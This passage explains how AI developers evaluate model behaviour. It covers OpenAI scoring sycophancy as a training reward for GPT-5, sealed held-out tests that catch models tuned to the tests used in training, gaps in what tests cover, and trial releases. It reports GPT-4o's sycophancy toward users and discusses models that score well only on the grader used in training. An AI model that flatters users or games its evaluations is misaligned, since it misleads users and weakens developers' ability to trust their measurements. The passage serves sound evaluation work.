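Developers sometimes have good reason to turn a check into a training target. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI scored responses for sycophancy and used the score as a reward in training GPT-5. On OpenAI's offline sycophancy evaluation, gpt-5-main scored 64% lower than GPT-4o (0.052 against 0.145, where lower is better). In early tests on real traffic, sycophancy was 69% less common in responses to free users and 75% less common in those to paying users.

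The results on real traffic are encouraging because users, rather than OpenAI, chose the prompts. These results don't fully answer the objection, though, because OpenAI doesn't say whether the same grader produced all the scores. If the same grader did, the agreement between them shows that the improvement carries over to new prompts but doesn't test the grader. A sycophancy score also wouldn't show whether the model had become too ready to contradict people who were right.

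Developers can use one set of tests to guide decisions during training and reserve another until they have chosen a final checkpoint. The reserved tests preferably have different questions and graders. If scores rise on the tests used during training but fall on the reserved ones, the developers have probably tuned the model to the tests they were using.

The disadvantage is that a sealed test reveals losses late, when most of the computation has been used. And once developers change the model because of the result, they have used the test in a decision. Suppose the test detects a certain loss 80% of the time, and developers keep submitting new versions until one passes. If they try up to five versions and all have the loss, there is a 67% chance that one will pass. They therefore need a new sealed test after each failure, which makes the method expensive. Keeping several small sealed tests,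 or paying an outside group to write new questions, would spread the cost.

### Qualities nobody thought to test

Sealing a test doesn't help if it measures the wrong things. Developers can only test for qualities they have thought of, and they often think of them after a failure. OpenAI added sycophancy to its deployment evaluations after withdrawing the GPT-4o update. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* describes later evaluations for emotional reliance and mental health, which the company built around cases that its existing models handled poorly. Adding tests this way is a sensible way to prevent known problems from returning, but it doesn't reveal new kinds of problems in advance.

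Open-ended checks are more likely to find something new. Readers can describe whatever seems different, a program can look for words that have become more common, and outside researchers can test abilities that the developers ignored. These methods produce many false leads, and someone still has to decide whether a change matters. OpenAI, for example, knew that its models were mentioning goblins more often months before it considered this a problem.

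After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said it would let concerns about behaviour block a launch, even if those concerns were based on testers' impressions and the A/B results looked good. It also planned an "alpha" phase in which volunteers would try some models before general release. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction when it used their feedback. Long-term satisfaction is probably a better proxy than an immediate thumbs-up, but it is still a proxy and takes longer to measure.

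A trial release works best for finding problems that are common or serious enough for a few people to report. If 1,000 volunteers each read 10 replies, a habit that occurs once in 10,000 replies will appear about once. If the habit is mentioning goblins, the volunteer who sees that one mention will have no reason to report it.
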